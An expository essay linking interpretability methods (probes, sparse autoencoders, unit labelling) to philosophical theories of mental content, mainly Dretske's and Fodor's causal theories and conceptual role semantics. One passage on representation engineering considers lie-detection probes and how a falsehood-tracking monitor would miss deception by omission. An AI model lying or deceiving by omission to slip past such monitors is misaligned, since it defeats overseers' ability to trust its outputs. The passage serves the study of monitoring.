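# When does a signal represent a concept? The coincidence problem and the content of neurons and directions in AI models

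## What it means to say that a neuron or a direction represents a concept

To say that part of an artificial neural network represents a concept is to say that its activity stands for something beyond itself, such as dogs, the colour red, the past tense, or the falsity of a statement. Such claims are common in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a trained network does by examining its internal computations. Researchers usually start by finding a part of the network that is active on, say, passages about dogs and inactive on nearly everything else, and they label it "dog". Philosophers of mind have studied a similar step since the late 1970s, because they want to know how a physical state, such as the firing of a group of brain cells, can be about one thing rather than another. Their theories offer competing accounts of what would make a label like "dog" correct,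 though they do not settle what any particular network represents.

### Neurons, directions and the tools for finding them

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer computes new numbers from the old ones, and the last layer predicts the next token. The list for one token at one layer is an activation vector, and a neuron supplies one entry in such a list. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) defines a neuron in a transformer, the design behind most current language models, as one of the intermediate numbers in a layer's feed-forward block. The neuron fires when that number is positive.

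A network need not devote one neuron to one concept, and many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things, so researchers also look at combinations of neurons. The activation vector is a point in a space with one axis per entry, and a direction is a line in that space. The projection of the vector onto a direction is a single number, found by multiplying each entry of the vector by the corresponding entry of the direction and adding the products. If two neurons have the values 3 and 1 and the direction is (0.6, 0.8), the projection is 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. A single neuron is just the direction (1, 0) or (0, 1). According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction, the projection measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of the direction to the activations pushes the model's behaviour towards the concept. In their survey *Understanding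 AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

One way to find a direction is to start with a concept, such as dogs. Researchers label passages as being about dogs or not, run the network on them, record the activations, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the labels from the activations. If the probe is linear, its weights give a direction. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns directions without being given a concept. It reconstructs each activation vector h as approximately Dz, where the columns of D are a large set of learned directions and z lists how much of each direction to use. Training penalises both the reconstruction error, ‖h − Dz‖², and the sum of the absolute values in z, so most entries of z end up at zero and each vector is reconstructed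 from only a few directions. Researchers call each learned direction a feature, and they have to name it by looking at what activates it. Neurons, directions and sparse-autoencoder features are competing candidates for what represents a concept, and this section uses "unit" for any of them.

Researchers can also go beyond observation and intervene, changing an internal state and measuring the effects downstream. Ablation deletes the state, usually by setting it to zero, and patching replaces it with the value from a different input. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the state. Suppose a researcher deletes a unit that fires on dogs, and the model can no longer complete "The puppy wagged its". The unit evidently contributes to this completion, but it may not represent dogs, since deleting a unit for tails or pets might have the same effect.

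### How a unit gets its label

Most labels come from the inputs that activate a unit most strongly. Feldhus and Kopf trace this practice to a 2023 project by Bills and colleagues, who tried to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. They gave GPT-4, a stronger model, the texts on which each neuron was most active and asked it for an explanation. To test the explanation, they gave a model only that explanation and a new text, had it predict the neuron's activation at each token, and measured the correlation between the predicted and real values. About 1,000 neurons, or 0.3%, scored 0.8 or more. Feldhus and Kopf add that even a high score is hard to interpret, because it may reflect the predicting model's skill at matching patterns.

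Later set-ups give the labelling model a wider range of examples. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the model that writes the label is given up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the range of nonzero activations. A second model then tests the label on separate articles, with up to 50 passages that activate the feature and 50 random passages that do not. A harder version of the test takes its inactive passages from places where a similar feature fires. Human annotators follow a similar procedure in *C²R* (2026), a paper on training sparse autoencoders. They are told to write a single sentence of at most 30 words on what the neuron is activating on, and then to give a verdict on 15 further examples. They are also told to try not to be "overly specific or overly broad". This is sensible advice, but it leaves annotators to decide how broad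 the label should be. If every activating passage concerns a dog, the passages don't determine whether "spaniel or similar", "dog", "pet" or "animal" has the right breadth.

### Vehicle and content

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is the state that does the representing, such as the activation of a neuron. The content is what that state is about, or what it represents as true. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the layout of the land is the content. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends this distinction to interpretability researchers because it splits one vague question into two that need different methods. The first is which vehicles a network uses, such as single neurons or directions that span many of them, and the second is what contents those vehicles carry.

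The word "feature" is used both for parts of a network and for properties of its input. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a post for interpretability researchers, collects examples from two influential papers. In a 2020 paper, Olah and colleagues describe features as "connected by weights", which places them inside the network, but also describe neurons "dedicated to recognizing dog related features", which places them in the picture of the dog. In a 2022 paper, Elhage and colleagues mostly use the word for properties of the input, such as a dog's snout, but sometimes use it for directions in activation space. It is safest to use the word only for what a sparse autoencoder finds.

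The distinction matters because a researcher can locate a vehicle precisely, delete it, amplify it and copy it into another run of the model without knowing its content. Careful work on vehicles can therefore leave a mistake about content undetected. Barez and colleagues define a feature, in the vehicle sense, as a structure in activation space whose activation predicts the presence or expression of a concept and is causally relevant to it. This definition rightly requires more than co-occurrence, but several concepts may meet both conditions for the same structure, and then the definition does not determine which of them is the structure's content.

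### The coincidence problem

If a unit fires when a concept is present and, more or less, only then, is that enough for the unit to represent the concept, and if not, what else does it take? This report calls that question the coincidence problem. The name is not standard; the terms used in the literature are "mere correlation", "the disjunction problem" and "indeterminacy".

Some researchers would say that statistical dependence is enough for representation. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, describe a permissive notion, fairly common in machine learning, on which any internal state represents whatever it statistically depends on, so long as the dependence is not spurious. A person's heart rate represents excitement in this sense. They accept that the notion suits some research projects well, but it does not in general assign a state one content rather than another,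 and it gives no principle for calling a state wrong. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, likewise accept the loose usage for engineering. They object when researchers slide from it to claims about representation in the philosophical sense, which also requires a state to play the right kind of role in the system.

In an invented example, a corpus holds 10,000 passages, 500 of them about dogs. One unit, called the dog unit, fires on 500 passages, and 450 of those are about dogs.

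| | About dogs | Not about dogs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit fires | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Unit silent | 50 | 9,450 | 9,500 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Precision, the share of firings that fall on dog passages, is 450/500 = 0.9. Recall, the share of dog passages on which the unit fires, is also 0.9. A third measure, mutual information, is how much knowing whether the unit fired reduces one's uncertainty about whether the passage is about dogs. It is the sum of p log₂(p/q) over the four inner cells of the table, where p is the proportion of passages in the cell and q is the proportion the cell would hold if firing and topic were independent. Here it is about 0.22 bits, out of a maximum of about 0.29 bits, which is the uncertainty about the topic before one looks at the unit. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) also uses information theory to measure how selective a neuron is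 for a single concept. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue between a philosopher and an AI researcher, notes that in early attempts to explain content in physical terms, philosophers looked for the right kind of mutual information between a state and the thing it is about.

The dog unit does well on these measures. If every dog in the corpus is a household pet, and the corpus contains no cats, hamsters or other pets, then the 500 passages about dogs are also the 500 passages about household pets. The label "household pet" then gets the same scores as "dog" (precision 0.9, recall 0.9 and 0.22 bits). The two labels will also tie on any other score that compares the unit's firing with the topics of these passages, even if we add more passages of the same kind.

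### Four ways for a match to fall short

A match can be an accident of a finite sample. Chance doesn't explain the dog unit's matches, since a unit that fired on 500 passages at random would hit about 25 dog passages, not 450. But accidental matches become likely when the sample is small and there are many units to search. Suppose a sample has 20 passages, five of them about dogs, and a unit fires on five passages at random. The chance that it fires on exactly the five dog passages is 1 in 15,504. If all 307,200 of GPT-2 XL's neurons behaved like that, about 20 of them would look like perfect dog detectors. Even the permissive notion of representation excludes these accidental matches, and testing the units on new passages will usually expose them.

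Testing the dog unit on new passages will not expose a confound. The unit may be responding to leads, vets and walks in the park, which appear in most passages about dogs and in a few about other things. Its correlation with dogs would then hold in any similar corpus, but only as a by-product. The way to check is to test it on passages that have dogs but none of these associated things, and on passages that have the associated things but no dogs. The 50 passages without dogs on which the unit fires are a good place to start. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) tries a systematic version of this, pairing inputs that strongly activate a neuron with similar inputs that do not. Labels written from both sets were more specific, and better at distinguishing activating inputs from others, than labels written from activating inputs alone.

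Household pets are a harder case because the two properties always occur together in the corpus, so no passage contrasts them. Feldhus and Kopf point out that the concepts in a dataset limit the descriptions anyone can draw from it; a labeller who never sees a passage about cats has little reason to write "pet". Adding such passages could separate these two properties, but some pairs coincide far beyond one corpus, and a few coincide everywhere (a triangle has three sides and three angles). Biologists face the same problem with animals. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* considers certain insect neurons whose activity might represent prey, a flying insect, a small target or a black dot. In its terms, a theory suffers from the indeterminacy problem if it allows several contents where science and common sense recognise only one.

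Suppose someone does test the unit on cats, and it fires on some of them. Its content may have been "household pet" all along, or it may be a dog unit that mistakes some cats for dogs, as a person can mistake a cow at night for a horse. The firing alone fits both descriptions. On a theory that a state means whatever causes it, the content is instead "dog or cat of the confusing sort", and the unit is never wrong. This is the disjunction problem. Chance and confounds make a unit look better than it is, but errors of this kind can make a unit that does represent dogs look worse, because it also fires on some cats. From a precision of 0.9 alone, we can't tell whether the missing tenth is due to a fault in the label, a fault in the method that found the unit, or a mistake by the network. So a perfect score is not sufficient for representation, and it may not be necessary.

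### Why the answer matters

This puzzle matters because researchers also use labels with higher stakes than "dog". *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) lists claims to have found directions for truthfulness, refusal and harmfulness. It also states a common standard, by which a direction that both detects a concept accurately and controls it effectively is evidence of how the model represents that concept. People want these directions for practical uses, such as detecting when a model is lying.

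Suppose every false statement in a test set is a lie. The labels "lie" and "false statement" then fit the test set equally well, as "dog" and "household pet" did, and the monitor scores well under either. But Williams and colleagues point out that jokes, fiction, role play and honest mistakes all produce falsehoods that are not lies, and that one can deceive by leaving something out, without saying anything false. Outside the test set, a monitor that tracks falsehood would raise false alarms on such falsehoods and miss deception by omission. In support of this worry, they report that the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann found problems in how existing truth probes generalise, and that Marks and Tegmark built new datasets in response.

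Goals raise a further difficulty because they are often states of affairs that do not exist yet, so there may be nothing in the input for a goal's representation to co-occur with. This matters to researchers in AI alignment, who try to ensure that AI systems pursue the aims people intend and would like to read a system's goals from its internal states.

Philosophers' answers fall into four families. Causal theories, surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, hold that a state is about the things that cause it. Their proponents try to separate the causes that fix its content (dogs) from those that do not (foxes in poor light). Contextual theories base content on a state's relations to other states in a larger system and on how the rest of that system uses it. Normative theories, including those in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological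 Theories of Mental Content*, derive content from the function of a state or its surrounding system, which it can have even when it fails to perform it. Interpretive views treat content as partly a description that an observer chooses because it is useful. They draw support from doubts like the one the philosopher Frances Egan raises in a comment on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, that neither informational nor teleological theories are enough to pick out contents as determinate as people assume mental representations to have.

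## Causal theories: content as what a state reliably indicates

Causal theories of content start from the sense in which smoke means fire, whether or not anyone sees it, and try to explain the content of all thoughts in terms of it. Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, called this natural meaning and contrasted it with the meaning of words and signals. It would be a contradiction to say that a patient's spots mean measles but he doesn't have measles. Three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full, but the conductor may be mistaken, and the rings mean the same even when half the seats are empty. Thoughts can also be false, so a causal theory has to explain how meaning that can be false arises from meaning that can't, which has proved very hard.

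Grice explained the bell's meaning by the intentions of the people who use it, but an intention has content too, and so does the agreement that "%" stands for percentages. These explanations must end with states whose content doesn't depend on the content of other states. Causal theorists want to explain the content of those states using only causes, laws and probabilities, which the rest of science needs anyway. If they succeed, a brain or a machine could think about dogs because of ordinary physical relations.

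A causal theory also explains how a thought can be about one thing and not another. The philosopher Dennis Stampe, whose 1977 paper prompted much of the later work, asked what makes a photograph a picture of Judy and not of her identical twin, Trudy. It is a picture of Judy because she played the right causal part in producing it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, resemblance can't be the reason, since the photograph looks as much like one twin as the other and may not look much like either. Most of the later work is about what the right causal part is.

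The view also fits scientific practice. Ryder (2009), in *Problems of representation II*, compares the senses to measuring instruments. A thermometer's tube has marks for 5°, 10° and 15°, and recognising a tuba may be a more complicated measurement on a scale with regions for "tuba", "trumpet" and "violin". Neuroscientists often work in this way. In 1959 Hubel and Wiesel found neurons in a cat's visual cortex that respond to slits of light at particular angles, and it is natural to say that such neurons represent orientation. *Locating representations in the brain*, which introduces a collection of papers by philosophers and neuroscientists, reports that when neuroscientists make clear what they mean by "representation", they often mean a causal or statistical link with a stimulus. It concludes that this usage is at best severely limited. Eric Thomson, in a comment on *Was Psychosemantics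 a Failure?*, is more hopeful. He argues that experimenters who study sensory coding use information theory because it helps them, so information is probably necessary for content even if it isn't sufficient. The practice shows that the measurements are useful, but not that they determine what a neuron represents, since two contents can go with the same measurements.

### Dretske's definition

Causal theorists disagree about which relation determines content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Stampe relied on causation between individual things, Jerry Fodor on laws that connect properties, and Fred Dretske on information. Dretske's theory, from his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, is a good place to start because it includes an exact definition.

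Dretske adapted the mathematical theory of communication, which measures how much information passes along a channel on average. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, points out that there is no meaningful average of the news that one's grandmother has had a stroke and the news that one's daughter is getting married. One can average only the amounts. The dog unit's 0.22 bits of mutual information are an average of this kind, so they leave open what one learns from its firing. Dretske wanted to define the information in a single signal:

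> A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1.

Here s might be a car's fuel tank, F the condition of having some petrol left, and r the reading on the gauge. The letter k stands for what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. If a chess player already knows that her opponent's knight is on one of two squares, a signal that it is not on one of them carries the information that it is on the other. Someone who doesn't know this gets less information from the same signal. The second half of the definition excludes whatever the receiver could have been sure of without the signal.

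Dretske gave three arguments for the demanding requirement that the probability be exactly 1. First, suppose 0.9 were enough. A signal could then make it 0.91 likely that a bird is a duck and 0.91 likely that it is male, and so carry both pieces of information, without carrying the information that the bird is a male duck, because the probability of both together may be lower than 0.9 (it is about 0.83 if the two are independent). Second, information could disappear along a chain. If C makes B 0.91 likely, and B makes A 0.91 likely, the probability of A given C may still be below 0.9, although every link met the standard. Dretske held that a perfect copy of a perfect copy should preserve what was in the original, and he called this the xerox principle. Third, he linked information with knowledge. Someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones doesn't know that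 it is red, so Dretske saw no reason to suppose that she has the information that it is.

These arguments show the problems with a lower threshold, but the strict one has problems too. In *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske's book, Suppes thought the requirement was a mistake, though not one fatal to the general plan. Dretske acknowledged the sceptical worry that hardly any real signal would meet the requirement.

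The definition does handle accidental correlations well. If our phones ring independently, the ringing of mine carries no information about yours, even if yours happens to ring whenever mine does. Similarly, if my thermometer reads 72°F, it carries information about my room but not yours, even if your room is also at 72°F. The reading would have been lower if my room had been colder, but a change in your room's temperature would not have affected it. Dretske adds that if all the spheres in some area happen to be plastic, a neural state can carry the information that a thing is spherical without carrying the information that it is plastic.

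So Dretske's probabilities can't be frequencies in a sample, because a count of past calls would give a conditional frequency of 1 even if the two phones had always rung together by luck. It is less clear what the probabilities are. Cohen's *Information and Content* cites an objection by the philosopher Barry Loewer that none of the standard interpretations of probability works.

A signal that carries the information that something is square also carries the information that it is a rectangle, a parallelogram and not a circle. Dretske used nesting to pick out a single content from all this information. One piece of information is nested in another if the second carries the first, and the content of a state is the information that isn't nested in anything else the state carries. In this example, the content is "square".

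### Cows, retinas and rabbit parts

Fodor's best-known objection to Dretske is the disjunction problem. Suppose that seeing a horse causes a "horse" state in someone, and that seeing a cow on a dark night causes it too. The probability of a horse given the state is then less than 1, so by Dretske's definition the state carries only the information that there is a horse or a cow at night. That information is true on both occasions, so by this definition the person who sees the cow has made no mistake. Ryder finds the same problem even in a thermometer. If there is a small hole in the glass, the column can stand at the 10° mark when the temperature is 12°. The column then strictly indicates only that one of many alternatives holds, such as 10° with no hole, 10.5° with a small hole, or 11° with a larger one.

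The problem also arises when no one has made a mistake. The question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" can make someone think of a dog, and so can the thought of a bone. A causal theory has to explain why the resulting thought is not partly about the question or the bone.

Ryder shows why it is hard to equate what a state represents with whatever it correlates with most strongly, even if the correlation is imperfect. The strongest correlate of a "tuba" judgement is something like a tuba at close range in good light, but the light isn't part of what one judges. A looser standard of correlation that includes tubas in other conditions may also include a euphonium that looks like a tuba because a small person is holding it. A single standard also won't work for every judgement, since people are much better at judging some things than others. To choose a separate standard for each judgement,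 we would already need to know the judgement's content.

The distality problem arises even when nobody makes a mistake. When someone sees a dog, light reflected from the dog forms an image on the retina, which leads to activity further inside the brain. The "dog" state could be about any of these, since each helps cause it. A fuel gauge's needle likewise depends on both the petrol in the tank and the current in a wire. We say that the gauge measures petrol, but a theory that appeals only to reliable causes has to explain why it doesn't measure the current instead.

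Causal theories also have trouble with properties that always occur together. Suppose every creature with a heart has kidneys, and vice versa. Then creatures with hearts cause the same states as creatures with kidneys, which *Locating representations in the brain* counts against the view that causation fixes content. Ryder thinks laws can separate the two properties. A creature could have a heart and no kidneys, and a state that depended on hearts would respond to it. This seems right, and Dretske dealt with the plastic spheres in the same way. But no possible case separates equilateral triangles from equiangular ones, or a rabbit from what the philosopher W. V. Quine called "undetached rabbit parts", which are parts of a rabbit that are still joined together. Dretske accepted that a signal can't have one such content without the other. Cohen shows that Dretske's definition in fact rules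 out both, because each piece of information carries the other, so each is nested in the other and neither can be the content of any signal.

### Learning periods and ideal conditions

Dretske's answer to the disjunction problem was that a state gets its content while the subject is learning. A child learns to recognise horses in good light, with a clear view and a teacher at hand. The "horse" state then occurs only when there is a horse, so it carries the information that there is a horse, and that becomes its content. If a cow on a dark night later causes the same state, the state still has that content and is therefore false.

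Cohen objects that there may be no clear point at which learning stops, that innate states have no learning period, and that a child can learn the word "aardvark" entirely from pictures without its coming to mean pictures of aardvarks. Fodor's objection is more serious. If a cow had wandered past on a dark night while the child was still learning, it would have caused the "horse" state then too. So even during learning, the state carried only the information that there was either a horse or a cow at night. Dretske can't reply that no cow appeared, because he insists elsewhere that information depends on what would have happened. He could say that the teacher meant the child to learn about horses, not cows, but the teacher's intention has content, and content is what the theory was supposed to explain.

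Another reply is that a state represents what would cause it under ideal conditions, which is roughly what Stampe suggested. A tree adds one ring in a normal year, so twelve rings mean twelve years, even though a very bad season may leave no ring. Similarly, only horses would cause the "horse" state in good light and at close range, so we can treat the cow at night as an error.

However, no single set of conditions is ideal for perceiving everything. A microscope is ideal for seeing a paramecium but useless for seeing an aardvark, and bright light makes tubas easier to see but stars harder. To choose the right conditions for a state, we seem to need to know what the state represents. The right conditions also depend on what else a person believes, since someone who thinks that aardvarks are too small to see won't think "aardvark" when one walks in.

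Even if the ideal conditions can be specified, they don't solve the distality problem, because a retinal image of a dog is present in good light as well as bad. Fodor also asked why a "dog" state that means dog in good light should mean the same in bad light. It might mean dog in good light and dog or fox in bad light. Without an answer, the theory again can't explain error.

### Asymmetric dependence

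Fodor had once favoured ideal conditions himself. The theory he developed in 1987 and 1990 relies instead on a difference between the two causal connections. Cows cause the "horse" state only because horses do, since a cow at night has to look like a horse to have this effect. Horses don't cause it because cows do. If the person learned to tell cows from horses in the dark, cows would stop causing the state and horses would carry on. As Cohen sets out the 1990 version, a state S has the content "horse" if three conditions hold:

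1. It is a law that horses cause S.
2. Horses have actually caused some instances of S.
3. If anything else actually causes S, its doing so depends asymmetrically on horses causing S.

One law depends asymmetrically on another if the first would fail without the second, but the second would hold without the first. The laws hold only other things being equal, so a horse that passes unnoticed is not a counterexample. Fodor also required the dependence to hold at a single time, regardless of history. Pavlov's dogs salivated at a bell only because food had made them salivate, but salivation doesn't mean food. On Fodor's account, the connection between the bell and salivation would depend on the connection between food and salivation only if breaking the food connection now would immediately break the bell connection.

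Fodor's solution to the disjunction problem needs neither a teacher nor a list of ideal conditions. Cummins (1989), in *Covariance II*, argues that the asymmetry it relies on doesn't exist. Suppose someone mistakes shrews for mice. Mice cause the "mouse" state through their look, and shrews cause it because they share that look. If the look stopped causing the state, mice would no longer cause it and neither would shrews, as Fodor requires. But this is also a way to stop shrews from causing the state, and it stops mice too, so the dependence runs both ways. To get the asymmetry, we must break the link between the look and the state in the mouse's case, but the link between the animal and the look in the shrew's. Cummins concedes that Fodor could write this into the definition, and says he has no decisive argument against doing so, but he doubts that the result would explain why the state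 means "mouse".

Cummins also describes a tribe whose children practise catching shrews so that they can one day catch a mouse for a potion. A girl called Broomhilda has never seen a mouse and couldn't tell one from a shrew, but she knows that the potion requires a mouse. The state that shrews cause in her would not be connected with them if the tribe didn't want mice, and it would not be connected with mice if she hadn't practised on shrews. Each connection depends on the other, yet she is surely thinking about mice. Fodor again answers that only her present dispositions count. That may solve the problem for Broomhilda, but a similar one arises even when history is ignored. Before chemists could distinguish jadeite from nephrite, people called both minerals jade. Neither could lose its power to cause the "jade" state unless the other lost it too, so by Fodor's conditions the state can't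 mean jadeite or nephrite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that it can't even mean jade, since that connection and the other two also depend on each other.

Another objection is that a blow to the head or an electrode in the brain might cause the "horse" state independently of horses, which would violate the third condition. Fodor replied that his conditions are sufficient for content but not necessary, so a state that fails them may have content for some other reason. He was trying to show how a physical state could have content, not how every state gets it. Ryder points out that if every mental state can have such causes, the theory may not apply to any of them. The third condition mentions only actual causes, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it, since people do suffer blows to the head.

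The objection that seems hardest to answer is that Fodor has the explanation backwards. If cows can set off a particular group of neurons only because horses can, the obvious explanation is that the neurons' firing means "horse" and the person has mistaken a cow for a horse. But that explanation relies on the meaning, which the dependence was supposed to explain. Fodor's general position was that only the existence of a reliable connection matters, not the mechanism behind it, which may well involve other thoughts. Cummins compares this to defining caloric, the fluid once thought to make things hot, as whatever increases in a pan of water on a stove, which picks something out without explaining what it is.

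Fodor replied to the distality problem that indefinitely many patterns of stimulation can make a person think of a tuba, including those produced by a report in any language she understands. He argued that a law can mention tubas but not an endless list of patterns. Ryder accepts this for beliefs but not for simple, built-in perceptual states, which may respond to a fixed set of patterns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a further difficulty that applies even to beliefs. If the connection between tubas and the "tuba" state consists of many separate routes through sights and sounds, the general connection could break without breaking the last step of any route. There would then be no basic law on which all the others depend.

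Properties that can't occur apart defeat the theory more directly. Rabbits can't cause a state without undetached rabbit parts also causing it, so neither connection can depend asymmetrically on the other. In 1994 Fodor suggested that a thinker's inferences could settle which of the two she has in mind. Critics have disputed whether this works, but even if it does, content depends partly on a state's relations to other states and not only on its causes in the world.

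### What the dog unit indicates

Taken strictly, Dretske's definition implies that the dog unit does not carry the information that a passage is about dogs, because 50 of its 500 firings are on other passages. It carries only the information that the passage is about dogs or belongs to whatever group those 50 come from. A defender could restrict the claim to certain kinds of passage, but would have to choose them without relying on whether the unit is right about them.

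Another causal theory relies on recall. According to Robert Rupert's Best Test Theory (1999), a term in a thinker's mental language refers to the natural kind whose members most efficiently cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with one kind that causes a term on four of six encounters, another on three of three, and another on one of four. The term refers to the second kind, though the first has caused it more times. Errors are possible on this theory because less efficient kinds can still cause the term. But a rule based only on efficiency can give a strange answer when some kinds are rare. The dog unit fires on nine-tenths of the passages about dogs, but if it also happens to fire on all three passages about wolves, the rule implies that it represents wolves.

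The distality problem also takes a new form in a language model, which receives tokens and has no direct contact with dogs. A story about an imaginary dog would presumably make the unit fire just as a news report about a real one does, so its firing can't guarantee that a dog exists. The remaining candidates for its content are the topic of the passage and the tokens themselves. Fodor would say that there are endlessly many ways to write about dogs, and that only the topic can figure in a law. This reply is weaker for a language model than for a person, because a model with a fixed vocabulary and a limit on input length can receive only finitely many inputs, though far too many to write out.

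Causal theories handle chance and confounds much better. A unit that matches dogs by luck carries no information about them on Dretske's account, and no law connects the two on Fodor's. It is also easier to test what would have happened in a network than in a brain, because we can rewrite a passage and run the network on it again. If the unit depends on leads and vets, a causal theory rightly gives it content related to them. Whether it would fire on a passage about a cat is also a fact about the network, even if the corpus has no cats. The method fails only for properties that no passage could separate.

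Error remains the hardest case. If the unit does fire on some cats, we could try to apply Fodor's test by retraining the network. The test requires that the unit still fire on dogs once we train it to ignore cats, and that it stop firing on cats once we train it to ignore dogs. Suppose it meets the first requirement. Whether it meets the second depends on how we retrain it. If we teach it to ignore the words that passages about dogs and cats share, it will stop firing on both. If we teach it to respond only to cats, it will go on firing on cats. Fodor needs a reason to count only the first kind of retraining, and the reason can't be that the unit represents dogs.

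## Contextual theories: content as a state's place in a larger system

Contextual theorists think a state's content depends on its relations to other states in the same system, on the parts of the system that take it as input (its consumers), and on the task the system performs. They think causal theories leave out most of what matters by explaining content through the connection between a state and the thing it is about. On their view, a signal has no content in isolation. If someone removed the dog unit from its network and wired it to fire on the same 500 passages, it would keep its precision and recall but no longer represent dogs or anything else.

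Contextual theorists disagree about which relations matter. Some focus on inference, and others on the kind of resemblance a map has to a landscape.

### What follows from a state

According to conceptual role semantics, also called inferential role semantics, a state gets its meaning from its role in reasoning. The word "and" is a simple example. Someone who accepts "it is raining" and "it is cold" is ready to accept "it is raining and it is cold", and someone who accepts the combined sentence is ready to accept each half. On this view, using a word this way is all it takes to mean "and" by it. Causal theories do little to explain this meaning, because "and" doesn't name anything in the world that could cause someone to use the word.

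*Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) extends the idea to words for ordinary objects. We can imagine postage stamps made of clear glass, stamps too small to see, and scent stamps used by intelligent ants. Nobody considered all of these when learning the word, so its meaning can't have come from a list of the things it applies to. In each case, roughly, someone pays for the stamp and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered. Similarly, most people can't say what force or mass ultimately is, but the equation f = ma still means something to them, because it relates force to mass and acceleration.

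Inference may also separate properties that always occur together. Someone who sees a single animal in a hutch and thinks "rabbit" will conclude that there is one, but someone who thinks "undetached rabbit part" will conclude that there are many. Quine replied that we could reinterpret the counting words too, so that "one" applies to all the parts of a single animal. His reply is an early sign of a problem for every theory in this family: a whole pattern of relations can have more than one interpretation.

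On this theory, what the dog unit represents depends partly on what happens after it fires. Suppose its firing makes the model more likely to write "barked" and less likely to write "miaowed", and suppresses the units that fire on cats and rabbits. These effects suit the label "dog" better than "household pet", even though the two labels fit all 10,000 passages equally well. If the only effect of its firing were to make a full stop slightly more likely, the unit would not mean "dog" on this theory, however well it matched the passages about dogs.

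Whether language models contain relations of the right kind is an empirical question. Piantadosi and Hill are optimistic because people's conceptual roles produced the text that the models learn from. They compare recovering those roles from text to working out a theory of gravity from the Moon's movements. They also cite evidence that models trained only on text recover much of the arrangement of colours. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that the patterns of inference in language models don't resemble the processing that conceptual role semantics describes. This doubt is reasonable for the dog unit, because making "barked" more likely is not obviously the same as concluding that something barked. A defender of the theory has to explain what turns an association into an inference.

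### Holism

When people began to pay by credit card, the idea of payment changed, and the meaning of "postage stamp" changed slightly with it. Piantadosi and Hill see this as a strength of their view, but it also leads to the best-known objection. If every relation counts, a difference anywhere in a system changes the content of everything else, a consequence called holism. Someone who knows that a card will pay for a stamp and someone who doesn't would mean different things by "stamp", so they could never quite disagree about stamps. Two networks trained from different random starting points would share no contents, and all of a single network's contents would change with each step of training.

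One way out is to say that only some relations fix meaning. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes several theories of word meaning that could be used this way. The linguist Barbara Partee emphasised sentences that a community treats as immune to evidence, such as "bachelors are unmarried males", and Jerrold Katz analysed "dog" into the components animate, mammal and canine. If only relations like these fix meaning, one can learn that the neighbour's dog bites without coming to mean something new by "dog". But Quine doubted that there is a principled line between sentences that are true by virtue of meaning and sentences that nobody happens to question. The line is even harder to draw in a network, where the dog unit's connection to "mammal" is the same kind of thing as its connection to "biscuit".

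The other response is to accept that contents are rarely identical and require only that they be similar. In *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, Durstewitz (2026) offers a way to measure how similar two people's concepts are. Participants write short responses to a word, and a language model converts each response into a vector. The distance between two people's concepts is (1 − c)/2, where c is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. It is 0 if the vectors point the same way, 0.5 if they are at right angles, and 1 if they point in opposite directions.

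This makes differences of meaning a matter of degree, which seems right, but it doesn't answer a strict holist. The model that produces the vectors treats "bark" as the same word with the same meaning in different people's responses, and a strict holist would deny that those people mean the same thing by it. Piantadosi and Hill cite a more helpful result. Researchers took word vectors learned separately from text in two languages and aligned them well enough to translate, without being told which words matched. The relations among words were similar enough in the two languages to identify the counterparts. So similarity of role doesn't have to presuppose sameness of meaning, although it remains unclear how similar two roles must be to share a content.

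### The missing tie to the world

Aligning two languages only relates words to other words. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an underwater telegraph cable between two islands. It learns the statistical patterns in the messages so well that it can take over one side of the conversation. It can use "coconut" in sensible sentences, but nothing it has learned would help it pick a coconut out of a pile of objects. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on text can't learn what words mean.

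Piantadosi and Hill reply that this argument assumes meaning depends on reference, the relation between a word and the things it picks out. "Justice" has no obvious referent and "perpetual motion machine" can't have one, yet we understand both. On their view, reference is one optional part of a conceptual role. The octopus lacks that part, just as people once lacked the knowledge that water is H₂O, but it may have others. Researchers are divided on whether a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports a 2022 survey in which about half of those working on language processing agreed that it could.

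The reply is more convincing for "justice" than for "dog". If a state has no connection with dogs, it is hard to see why its relations to other states should make it about dogs. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that a DOG state could be linked to PET and FURRY in indefinitely many coherent networks of states, and something has to determine which of them fits our world. They compare the problem to learning Chinese from only a Chinese dictionary, an example from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even theories based on inference need some interaction with the world. For instance, pointing at an animal and saying "this is a cat" links a word to perception. Others suggest that a model inherits its link to the world from the community whose words it learned.

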